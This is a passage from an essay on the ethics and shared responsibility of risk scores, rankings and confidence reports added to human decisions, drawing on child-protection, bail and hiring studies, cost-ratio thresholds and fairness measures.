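# Scores, Rankings and Confidence Reports Added to Human Decisions: Moral Problems and the Division of Responsibility

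## What a machine's judgment adds to a human decision

Decision support means giving a person a computed assessment of a case they have to decide. A judge setting bail may receive an estimate of how likely the defendant is to offend again, a doctor may receive a suggested treatment, and a bank employee may receive a credit score. Unlike in full automation, the person keeps the authority to decide. An *added judgment* is any machine evaluation that an organisation places alongside or on top of such a decision. The *decision-maker* is the person with formal authority over the case.

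Some of the best evidence on how this works in practice comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that American child-protection agencies receive four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. No agency can visit every family, so social workers spend a few minutes on each call and choose where to send an investigator. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing these workers a risk score. The county's Department of Human Services describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*), and other counties have since followed.

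These decisions went wrong long before anyone added scores to them. Caseworkers have prejudices, two of them can treat the same family differently, and most are short of time. To assess an objection to the added judgment, we therefore need to know whether the machine introduced the problem or the human decision already had it. Whether the machine introduces new problems, and who should answer for them, depends a good deal on which kind of judgment the organisation adds.

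### Four additions to one decision

A school nurse calls a child-protection hotline about a seven-year-old who has come to school hungry and in dirty clothes for two weeks. Nobody answers the phone at the child's home. A caseworker has to decide whether to send an investigator or close the report, and at first has only the nurse's account, the county's files and some experience of similar calls.

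The agency first adds a *score*, a number attached to one case that usually estimates how likely some outcome is. This family gets 16 out of 20. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that its score comes from administrative records and reflects the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Grimon and Mills studied a similar tool in a Colorado county. Most of its predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection, and the new allegation was not an input. If the tool in the example works the same way, the nurse's call, which the caseworker has to judge, does not affect the 16. In the Colorado county, a score of 15 corresponded to a 14 percent chance of removal and a score of 20 to 48 percent, so even at the highest score removal was slightly less likely than not. The screen displayed these percentages,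 but the workers seem to have discussed only the score.

A *ranking* orders cases against one another, so a family's position depends on every report waiting that morning. The family can drop from third to ninth because six other families' reports are placed above theirs, even if nothing has changed at home. New York City's Administration for Children's Services launched a tool of this sort in 2018. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), the agency computes risk from 279 variables to pick the 200 or 300 cases a month that senior staff will review, out of tens of thousands of investigations a year.

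The third addition is a label beside the 16 that reads "low confidence". A *confidence report* states how sure the system is of its own output, based on information about the model, such as how much data it had on this family. People easily confuse it with a score, since both can be percentages. If the score gives a child a 14 percent risk, the confidence report describes how sure the system is of that 14 percent. Caseworkers sometimes judge a score's reliability themselves. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in Douglas County, Colorado, that found a score of 1 surprisingly low and attributed it to the family's probable lack of history.

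Finally, the caseworker marks the report "close", and the software displays a notice that this decision is unusual for a case of this type. This notice is a *check*, a machine evaluation of a decision that the person has made or is about to make. Its inputs now include the caseworker's own choice, and its output is as much about the caseworker as about the family. Allegheny County's tool comes close to this. When the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. A supervisor who disagrees has to *override* it, that is, depart from what the added judgment recommends, and supervisors do so regularly.

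After all four additions, the caseworker still signs.

### Before, after or never

The same number can have different effects depending on when the person sees it. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review of the research for the French data-protection authority, describes a trade-off. Advice that comes first can anchor the person, making it harder to depart from that advice. Advice that comes after a provisional decision leaves room for an independent view, but by then the person is reluctant to change course, so the advice may have little effect.

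Teams in two Colorado counties saw the score at different points in their discussions. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a team member looked up the score after the group had heard the allegation but before it deliberated, and the score shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm. In Douglas County, staff had instructions to finish their discussion and reach an assessment before opening the score. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of meetings there, which covered 207 reports (some with a score, some without) at about twelve minutes each, and found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. Timing may partly explain the difference, though neither study randomised it and the counties differed in other ways.

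Some people involved in a decision never see the machine's judgment. In Allegheny County, the investigator who visits the home does not get the score, and so decides independently of it whether there was maltreatment. In New York, The Markup reports, the agency tells neither the family nor the caseworker whose investigation is under review that an algorithm flagged the case. A senior specialist may then call a meeting and direct further interviews or a consultation with lawyers. The algorithm's output can therefore change what the caseworker does without giving the caseworker a chance to weigh it.

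### Who takes part, and responsible in which sense

The caseworker's name is on the form, but other people's choices also shape the decision. A *developer* built the model; Allegheny County hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. Somebody set the *threshold*, the score at which the agency recommends or takes a different action. In Allegheny County, the leadership did this with some input from frontline staff. The *organisation* decided to use a tool, wrote the procedures and set the caseloads. The *affected people*, here the child and the parents, may know nothing about the arrangement. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* reports interviews with thirteen parents about New York's agency, two of whom knew about its algorithms.

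Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, argues that a seemingly mechanical aid is a series of human decisions about whether to support a given choice by machine, what data and process to use, and what to do with the output. Dividing those decisions has a drawback, because developers write general rules before any real case arrives, while decision-makers have practical knowledge of exceptions that no rule captures. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, warn that some problems go unaddressed because each side assumes the other is handling them. The nurse's call could be an example, if the developer counts on the caseworker to weigh the allegation and the caseworker, unsure of the inputs, assumes that the score already includes it. In Douglas County, some staff admitted that they did not know which records went into the score.

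*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four senses in which any of these people could be called "responsible." Suppose the caseworker closes the nurse's report and the child is in hospital a month later.

- *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position: the caseworker had a duty to read the file before signing.
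- *Causal responsibility* is how far someone's action made a difference to the outcome: closing the report contributed to the injury if a visit would have prevented it.
- *Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of blame or praise, or owing an answer: the caseworker owes one if sending an investigator was a real option and the danger was foreseeable.
- *Liability* is a legal obligation to bear the consequences: a court may order the agency to pay compensation for its employee's negligence, whoever deserves the blame.

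Porter and colleagues treat causation as all-or-nothing. An action counts as a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that test the caseworker, the developer and the manager who set the threshold can all be causes, and none of them is to blame merely for that. Moral responsibility also requires control and knowledge, and blame further requires a failure of duty or care. On this account software can have tasks but no duties or guilt, so an inquiry has to go back to people and institutions. Philosophers dispute whether it will always find a responsible person or institution, or whether there is sometimes a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which somebody ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

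### Relying too much and too little

People may follow an added judgment when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or ignore it when it is right (*under-reliance*), and experiments have produced both. Barot recounts one in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, and those given a wrong recommendation by the machine did worse than those given none. In another, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes went back to human forecasts, although the humans erred up to twice as often.

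In real agencies, it is harder to tell whether people rely on a score too much or too little, because the rate of agreement does not show who was right. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. This looks like under-reliance, although one team that closed a report with a score of 19 may well have been right, since the concerns about the parents' substance use lay in the past and the agency had already investigated them. More troubling, the caseworkers in these transcripts looked for faults in scores that went against them but never in scores that agreed with them.

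A better test came from Allegheny County, where a software fault made some of the scores shown to screeners wrong during the tool's first year. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines this episode. The department's summary of the research reports that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones they were shown. They must have judged the risk from the rest of the file. This is evidence against blind deference among those staff, but weaker evidence about newcomers, since *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers kept closer to the score than colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed.

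### The human decision on its own

The case for decision support starts from how people decide without it. Solove and Matsumi, who are sceptical of this case, call it the "Awful Human Argument" in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They pair it with a "Better Together Argument", which holds that people and machines together decide better than people alone.

Past practice in Allegheny County gives the first argument some support. Staff had hundreds of data elements on each family but no efficient way to use them in the time available. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the model's own estimate, so the figures measure how far staff departed from the model, which is not quite the same as how often they were wrong. Whether a family was investigated also depended partly on who took the call. *Heterogeneity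 in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior workers were much more likely than junior workers to order an investigation, even after controlling for the score and other features of the case.

Randomised trials now support the second argument. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children in a trial where teams could look up some families in the scoring tool but not others. Access to the score cut hospital admissions for injury by 21 percent, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Hospital records are a better measure here than the agency's own findings, which might fall only because the agency had stopped looking. The effect on a broader index of harm was small, 0.05 standard deviations, and only just significant (p = 0.046). Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after accounting for risk. When teams had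 the score, they treated low-scoring Black children much like other low-scoring children. Black children made up about four percent of the sample, which is weak support for a general claim, but Rittenhouse (2026) also found that Allegheny County's tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who had the score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

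Meyer describes a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than the person or the aid alone, whichever is better. By contrast, Grimon and Mills's simulations indicate that their teams with the score probably outperformed the algorithm alone. This is likely because the teams knew the allegation, which the model lacked, and the score saved them some searching through old files.

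There is less evidence that scores make human decisions more consistent. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found no significant change in screeners' consistency within age or race groups, though the samples were probably too small to detect one. People who see the same score may still give it different weight.

Solove and Matsumi object that a machine works from what someone has quantified and tends to leave out the rest of a family's life, so it does not decide as an unbiased person would. In a report from Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020), a technology-policy researcher who reviewed the Allegheny plans warned against romanticising either human or machine judgment. A separate ethical review approved the tool, chiefly because it was more accurate than earlier practice. That reason is sound as far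 as accuracy goes, but it does not address any new problems the tool may create.

In New York, a model has changed how an existing bias affects child welfare investigations. People report Black families to the city's child welfare agency at seven times the rate of white families, and the agency conceded in an internal audit that the model's training data probably contained bias. The same audit found that the model was better at identifying past cases of severe harm than the agency's previous criteria, such as whether a child was under one year old. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* reports that the agency defends its algorithms on the grounds that they only put cases in order for staff to review. But the model uses a pattern from 2013 and 2014 cases to sort today's investigations, and the caseworkers who might correct for that pattern do not know when it has affected one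 of their cases.

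## How a score brings value judgments into a decision

The 16 on the caseworker's screen is the result of a series of choices, though it looks like a measurement of the danger to the child. Somebody picked an event to predict and the records to predict it from, fitted a model that turns those records into a probability, and divided the probabilities into twenty bands. Somebody else may have decided that the top bands call for an investigation. Each choice had a reasonable alternative that could have sent investigators to different families.

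### What the score predicts

No agency has a database of children in danger, so developers train the model on some recorded event that tends to accompany danger. That event was removal from home for both the Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills studied and Allegheny County's tool. Grimon and Mills explain that removal involves some discretion but is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files. A new report would be a weaker sign, since anyone can make one, and deaths are too rare to train a model on.

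Using removal as the outcome to predict is a problem because the agency and the courts themselves decide which children to remove, so a family's score is partly a forecast of what the agency will do. If a county's staff have removed children from poor families more readily than equally endangered children from rich families, a model that predicts removals accurately will give poor families higher scores.

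Developers can check a score against events that the agency does not control. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes a validation against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents. Such a check can show that high-scoring children are in more danger on average, but these incidents are so rare that it can hardly show that poor and rich children with the same score are in equal danger.

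*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) analyzes caseworkers' notes and argues that easily quantified factors give a biased picture of families. It also argues that the child-welfare system is itself a risk, because caseworkers over-surveil parents who have little say. If that is correct, removing a child is one of the harms an agency should try to avoid, but the model treats removal only as a sign of some other harm.

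The choice of records matters as much. Douglas County's tool uses 460 predictors, drawn from child-welfare files and public-benefit data for the Denver area outside the county. If two families have the same troubles but only one has applied for benefits, that family will have more records in the data. The tool omits parents' criminal records, which keeps uneven policing from affecting the score but also excludes some information about violence at home.

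Both leaving a variable out of a score and including it can raise questions of fairness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that models that ignore sex tend to overpredict reoffending by women. The court tools do not use race, but they do use age, which correlates with race in American criminal data.

State laws let an agency intervene when someone has harmed a child or created a substantial risk of imminent harm. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) points out that predictions made without the facts of the current report do not fully match that standard.

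So far the moral choices belong mostly to the developers and the county managers who approved their design. Earlier caseworkers and judges also contributed, without knowing it, because their decisions about whether to remove a child became the training data.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose the family's score of 16 means a 16 percent probability, leaving aside the doubts about what it is a probability of. The caseworker could mistakenly investigate a family where no harm was coming (a *false positive*) or close the report on a child who then comes to harm (a *false negative*). C_FP and C_FN stand for how bad these mistakes are, and p stands for the probability of harm.

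Investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the visit is needless if no harm was coming. Closing the report has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Investigating is the better choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, and the agency should investigate this family. If a missed case is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 0.20 and the agency should close the report. The facts about the family are the same either way, and more data on the family would not settle whether 9 or 4 is correct.

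The calculation also works in reverse, because a threshold t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless investigation. In Grimon and Mills's county, where a score of 15 meant a 14 percent probability, a rule of investigating scores of 15 and above would imply a ratio of about 6. A rule of investigating only scores of 20, which meant 48 percent, would treat the two mistakes as almost equally bad, a position few child-protection managers would defend in public. The same rule would imply a ratio of nearly 2 in Douglas County, where a score of 20 meant 35 percent.

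The formula works only if the tool has *calibration*, which real tools may not have. A tool is calibrated if, among cases given probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies of court tools report calibration. The studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would give 0.5, and six American pretrial tools range from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC does not measure whether the outcome occurs in 16 percent of the cases given a probability of 16 percent, so a tool can have a respectable AUC and still give the agency no basis for a threshold of 0.10.

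The formula also holds only if an investigation prevents the harm. If it prevents only a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN). With a cost ratio of 9 and an investigation that prevents half the harm, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and the family at 16 percent falls below it. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers in their trial reasoned somewhat like this, considering both how high the risk was and whether another visit would help. A family with a long file may have a high score because investigators have already come several times.

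The threshold also depends on whose harms the formula counts. An investigation is burdensome and often stigmatising for the family, who bear almost all of that harm. If the agency misses a case, a child can die, and the agency can also face bad press. Haim and Vaithianathan note that this gives agencies a reason to investigate too much. A manager who sets the threshold by asking which mistake would be worse for the agency will get a different number from one who asks which would be worse for the child and the parents.

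In many places nobody asks either question, because the budget determines the answer. The Colorado county investigated about 30 percent of reports. If it has staff for no more than that, the effective threshold is whatever score limits investigations to that share, and the officials who set the budget have in effect decided, probably without discussing it, how many needless visits to accept to avoid missing one child in danger.

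### Can the developer report a probability and leave values to others?

Philosophers of science had a version of this argument long before risk scores. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the fact that evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgment, so Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

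Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. His best reason was that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of evidence suits both. In the hotline case, Jeffrey's proposal would have the developer supply the 16 percent and the agency, which answers to the public, supply the 9 or the 4.

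The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in American courts, roughly follows this plan. It uses a person's age and criminal history to produce separate scores for missing court and for committing a new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a second component, the Decision Making Framework, which combines those scores with local policies, state law and available resources to recommend conditions of release. A county can revise its values in the framework without changing the PSA.

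Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that saying the probability is 16 percent means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, which raises the same problem again. I don't find this argument decisive, because Jeffrey can answer that a person may hold a degree of belief without accepting anything.

Heather Douglas made a stronger objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She looked at studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes false positives more likely and false negatives less likely. The probability a regulator receives already reflects the pathologists' decisions about these slides, and the regulator cannot remove their effect. Child-welfare records contain similar borderline cases. If a mother under pressure sends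 her son to live with his grandmother, someone has to decide whether to record it as a removal.

Jeffrey's division of labour has a benefit, because a calibrated 16 percent contains no view on how much worse a missed case is, and an agency that has to choose the ratio itself can publish and defend it. But calibration allows more than one score for the same family. A model that uses only old records might give this family 16 percent, while one that also uses the nurse's call might give 30. Both can be calibrated, because the first number averages over all families with such a file and the second only over those whose child has also come to school hungry for two weeks. With a threshold of 20 percent, only the second score leads to an investigation, so whoever chose the inputs has decided whether an investigator goes.

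A warning about what the number leaves out, which a defender of Jeffrey could ask the developer to attach, helps only if it reaches the person deciding. Caseworkers in Douglas County had three hours of training, which covered the fact that the score omits the current report, yet some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

Douglas concludes that scientists have the same duty as anyone else to think about the foreseeable consequences of their errors. But nobody elected the developers, and a county may not want their values to influence its hotline's decisions. Developers can meet this duty without imposing their values on the county if they show the agency their choices of outcome, records and inputs while it can still change them.

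### Equally accurate, unequally burdensome

Suppose the agency has done all this, and its tool is equally accurate for two groups of families. It may still burden them unequally. Three measures are needed to see why:

- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged children who would come to harm.
- The *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of children who would come to harm whom the tool fails to flag.
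- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of children who would be safe whom the tool flags anyway.

Let p now stand for a group's *base rate*, the share of its children who would come to harm. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of safe children, 1 − p, gives the equation that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

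FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Take a PPV of 0.6, an FNR of 0.4 and 1,000 reported children in each group:

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Children who would come to harm | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Children who would be safe | 700 | 850 |
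| Of these, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 7% |

A flagged child is equally likely to be endangered in either group (the PPV is the same), and the tool misses the same share of endangered children in both. Yet a safe child in the first group is almost two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 7 percent at the same PPV, the agency would have to raise that group's FNR to about 75 percent, missing 226 of the 300 endangered children instead of 120. It could instead give each group its own threshold, but then a flagged child's chance of being endangered would differ between the groups.

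This was the core of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The company replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, no model can satisfy every measure of fairness except in highly unusual circumstances, such as equal base rates. A survey of 11 studies found pretrial tools about equally valid across racial groups in most of the studies, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that it used the equivalent of PPV and that error rates might have shown a different result.

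Philosophers disagree about which measure matters. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagined people with coins of known bias, sorted into two rooms, and a predictor who knows each coin's bias exactly. The predictor treats nobody unfairly, yet the error rates in the two rooms can differ because the coins do. Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that fairness in a decision is about how the burden of mistakes falls on people, which error rates help us assess, while PPV helps us decide what to believe about a flagged person.

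Hedden's argument seems right about coins, but it depends on knowing the true bias of each coin, and a child-protection agency has only a rate of recorded removals. If one group's base rate is 30 percent partly because the agency has watched those families more closely, then equal PPV shows only that the score matches the agency's past conduct towards both groups equally well.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

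Even a careful agency will have trouble finding out how often it is wrong. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. In child protection, a child's file may show no removal because an investigator helped in time, or because the agency closed the report and nobody reported the child's injuries. A model trained on removals treats these two children alike.

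Some of a judge's mistakes are easier to see than others. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the arrest is recorded, but if a judge jails someone who would not have committed one, no record shows that the jailing was unnecessary. Judges who learn only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter.

One partial remedy uses the differences between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and how those people behave after release fills part of the gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 analysis of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that used this method. The analysts estimated that following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. But they had to try various assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail.

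A randomised trial avoids most of the guesswork. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first to test a risk score on real judicial decisions. At a first hearing, the judge chose between a *signature bond*, a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the arrested person must pay to be released. Clerks numbered the cases in sequence, and the judge received a printout with the PSA scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even.

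In the interim data, the judge gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 cases with it. Of the people given these bonds, 211 committed a new crime in the first group and 202 in the second. Visible mistakes, meaning signature bonds followed by a new crime, were 22.4 percent of all cases without the printout and 21.3 percent with it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the printout changed the rate of needless cash bail, although no one can identify the individuals who faced it. Cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the printout, so the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. People who got a signature bond and did stay out of trouble made up 52.4 percent of cases without the printout (494 people) and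 53.1 percent with it (503). This increase of 0.7 points implies that the share of people who faced needless cash bail fell by about the same amount. Neither change is large enough to distinguish from chance.

### What caseworkers and judges do with a score

These choices about outcomes, inputs and thresholds affect families only to the extent that somebody acts on the score. Caseworkers in Douglas County had to decide whether to investigate using a score from 1 to 20 and no set threshold, and Eiermann and colleagues found that they paid attention mainly to the two ends of the scale. One team, unsure about a complicated report, looked up the score, found an 8 and shrugged. Another caseworker called a 12 a "very neutral number". No team in the transcripts picked a probability above which it would investigate.

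When caseworkers looked for faults in a score they disagreed with, they said the tool gave too much weight to history or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context such as a parent's current counselling. Some of these explanations were good, since the tool did leave out the current report. Others rested on mistakes. For example, some caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records.

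High scores changed two decisions, both from closing a report to investigating it. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse led a caseworker to alert the colleagues who were already reviewing the child's case.

These transcripts come from one county soon after the tool arrived, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The statistics are also less conclusive than they seem. The estimated effect of one extra point on the log-odds of an investigation was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04. This is consistent with a family scoring ten points higher having about 1.8 times the odds of investigation.

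Larger studies find that the score changes decisions, but for different risk groups. In a large western county, a software accident let screening teams display the score in the morning but not in the afternoon, and Haim and Vaithianathan used this to measure its effect. Over about 130,000 observations, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports but made no difference to high-risk ones, and the effect faded with time. Vaithianathan leads the research centre that develops such tools, but this modest result does not favour them. In Northampton County, by contrast, Baron and colleagues found that the score changed decisions for the children at highest risk and hardly any others.

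In Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the Dane County judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 percent when the judge had, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the county would do better to follow the tool every time. The answer again depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a release followed by a new crime. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge alone does better than the tool alone. At lower ratios the data are inconclusive, and the tool alone did not do better at any ratio they tested.

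Danser and colleagues report the final results, from cases between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. The tool influenced judges' decisions most clearly at high scores. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58 percent when the judge did not. New crimes followed in 28 percent of all cases with the tool and 27 percent without, and missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Danser and colleagues suspect this is because the scores did not separate risky from safe people well in this county, and because bail could change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested.

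A March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concludes that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One pooled analysis of 22 studies did find less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending where courts used the tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The better studies cover few tools, nearly all in the United States. On present evidence, courts have more reason to worry that judges will disregard the scores than that they will obey them.

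*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on whether a better display could make people decide more fairly. In it, 48 members of the public each made 8 parole decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart supposedly showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The recommendations were simulated and carried no information, and the charts were randomly generated. Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy on black and on white candidates fell from 27 points when they decided alone to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts added. Daish and colleagues credit the fall largely to the charts.

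I doubt it, because the three conditions had different numbers of decisions. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time regardless of race will still show a gap by luck, and the gap will tend to be bigger when there are fewer decisions. The average gap from luck alone is about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16, and 14 over 32, which would account for nearly the whole pattern. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant, but an experiment with equal numbers would be more convincing. Participants also found the version with charts harder to use.

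### If a score rarely changes a decision

The Dane County results suggest that a score people mostly ignore can still raise moral problems, which an average effect near zero can hide. Danser and colleagues write that the tool caused no harm, which is true of the outcomes they measured. But of every hundred people with a score of 5, about 13 more had to post money to get out, and nobody was safer for it. Even a few hundred dollars is a real cost to someone without savings. Lower-scoring people faced cash bail less often, so the tool moved a burden from some people to others, based on scores that barely separated those who would miss court from those who would not.

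Value judgments still shape the decision when people ignore the score. If the caseworkers in Douglas County do not use the agency's trade-off between missed children and needless visits, they use their own, and judging by the transcripts, they seem never to state it. An agency could settle on a ratio of 9 to 1 at a public meeting and then find that its decisions follow the unstated ratio of whichever team reviewed the case.

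Ignoring a score can also hurt people. In Grimon and Mills's trial, giving caseworkers access to a score cut children's hospital admissions for injury by a fifth, and preventing such injuries is a strong reason to use a score even if it hurts a caseworker's professional pride. Yet workers with access did not investigate more high-scoring children than workers without it. They consulted the tool in at least 73 percent of decisions, and their notes suggest that it drew their attention to recent changes in the family. Low agreement with a score is therefore weak evidence that the score made no difference.

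An agency needs to know whether children and parents fare better when caseworkers have the score, and it owes it to the people whose records it uses to find out. The tool processes the file of every reported family, including the many that no investigator will visit, and the justification was that decisions would improve. If they do not, the agency has no good reason to use those files, even if no caseworker ever follows the score.

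## How a ranking distributes attention

A ranking orders cases against one another, so a family with a score of 16 can get a visit one day but not the next. Suppose forty reports have come in, the agency can send investigators to ten families, and the software sorts the families by score. The family with a score of 16 gets a visit only if nine or fewer families score higher.

A sorted list also leaves out the size of the gaps. If the tenth family is at 16 percent, the list looks the same whether the eleventh is at 15 percent or 4 percent. Without a threshold, the cut-off depends on how far down the list staff get before the working day ends.

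### Exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat attention as a scarce good that somebody has to share out. They give each position j in a list a weight v_j, the fraction of users who look at that position. A person's *exposure* is the weight of the position they hold. If the software varies the order from one user to the next, it is the average over the positions they might hold:

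Exposure of person i = Σ_j P_ij × v_j

Here P_ij is the probability that person i lands in position j. For the weights, Singh and Joachims use a convention from the evaluation of search engines, v_j = 1/log₂(1 + j). (They leave the base of the logarithm open. Base 2 gives the top position a weight of 1, and the ratios are the same in any base.)

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
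| Exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Suppose two job applicants score 0.81 and 0.80, meaning that 81 and 80 percent of the employers running this search would find them relevant. The first gets an exposure of 1.00 and the second 0.63. Their scores differ by only about 1 percent, but the second applicant gets 37 percent less attention, and would still get 37 percent less with a score of 0.20.

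Singh and Joachims extend the case to six applicants: three men with scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and three women with scores of 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Their formula gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is 45 percent less, although they state 30 percent in their introduction. They add that the small gap in scores could come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women. In that case, the bias of those few employers makes the women less visible to every employer who uses the list.

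Developers have a good reason to put the most relevant people first. As long as attention falls with rank, this order gives the reader the most value, however quickly attention falls. But this reason is based only on the reader's interests, and the people on the list also have interests.

The weights are an assumption about how people read, and real readers depart from them. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) describes evidence that visually prominent entries draw more attention than their position predicts. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 recruiters, other staff, job seekers and client companies of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. One recruiter admitted getting distracted at around the twentieth CV. The formula still gives the hundredth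 CV an exposure of 0.15, which is too high if the recruiter has stopped reading by then.

### Near-equals and unlike merits

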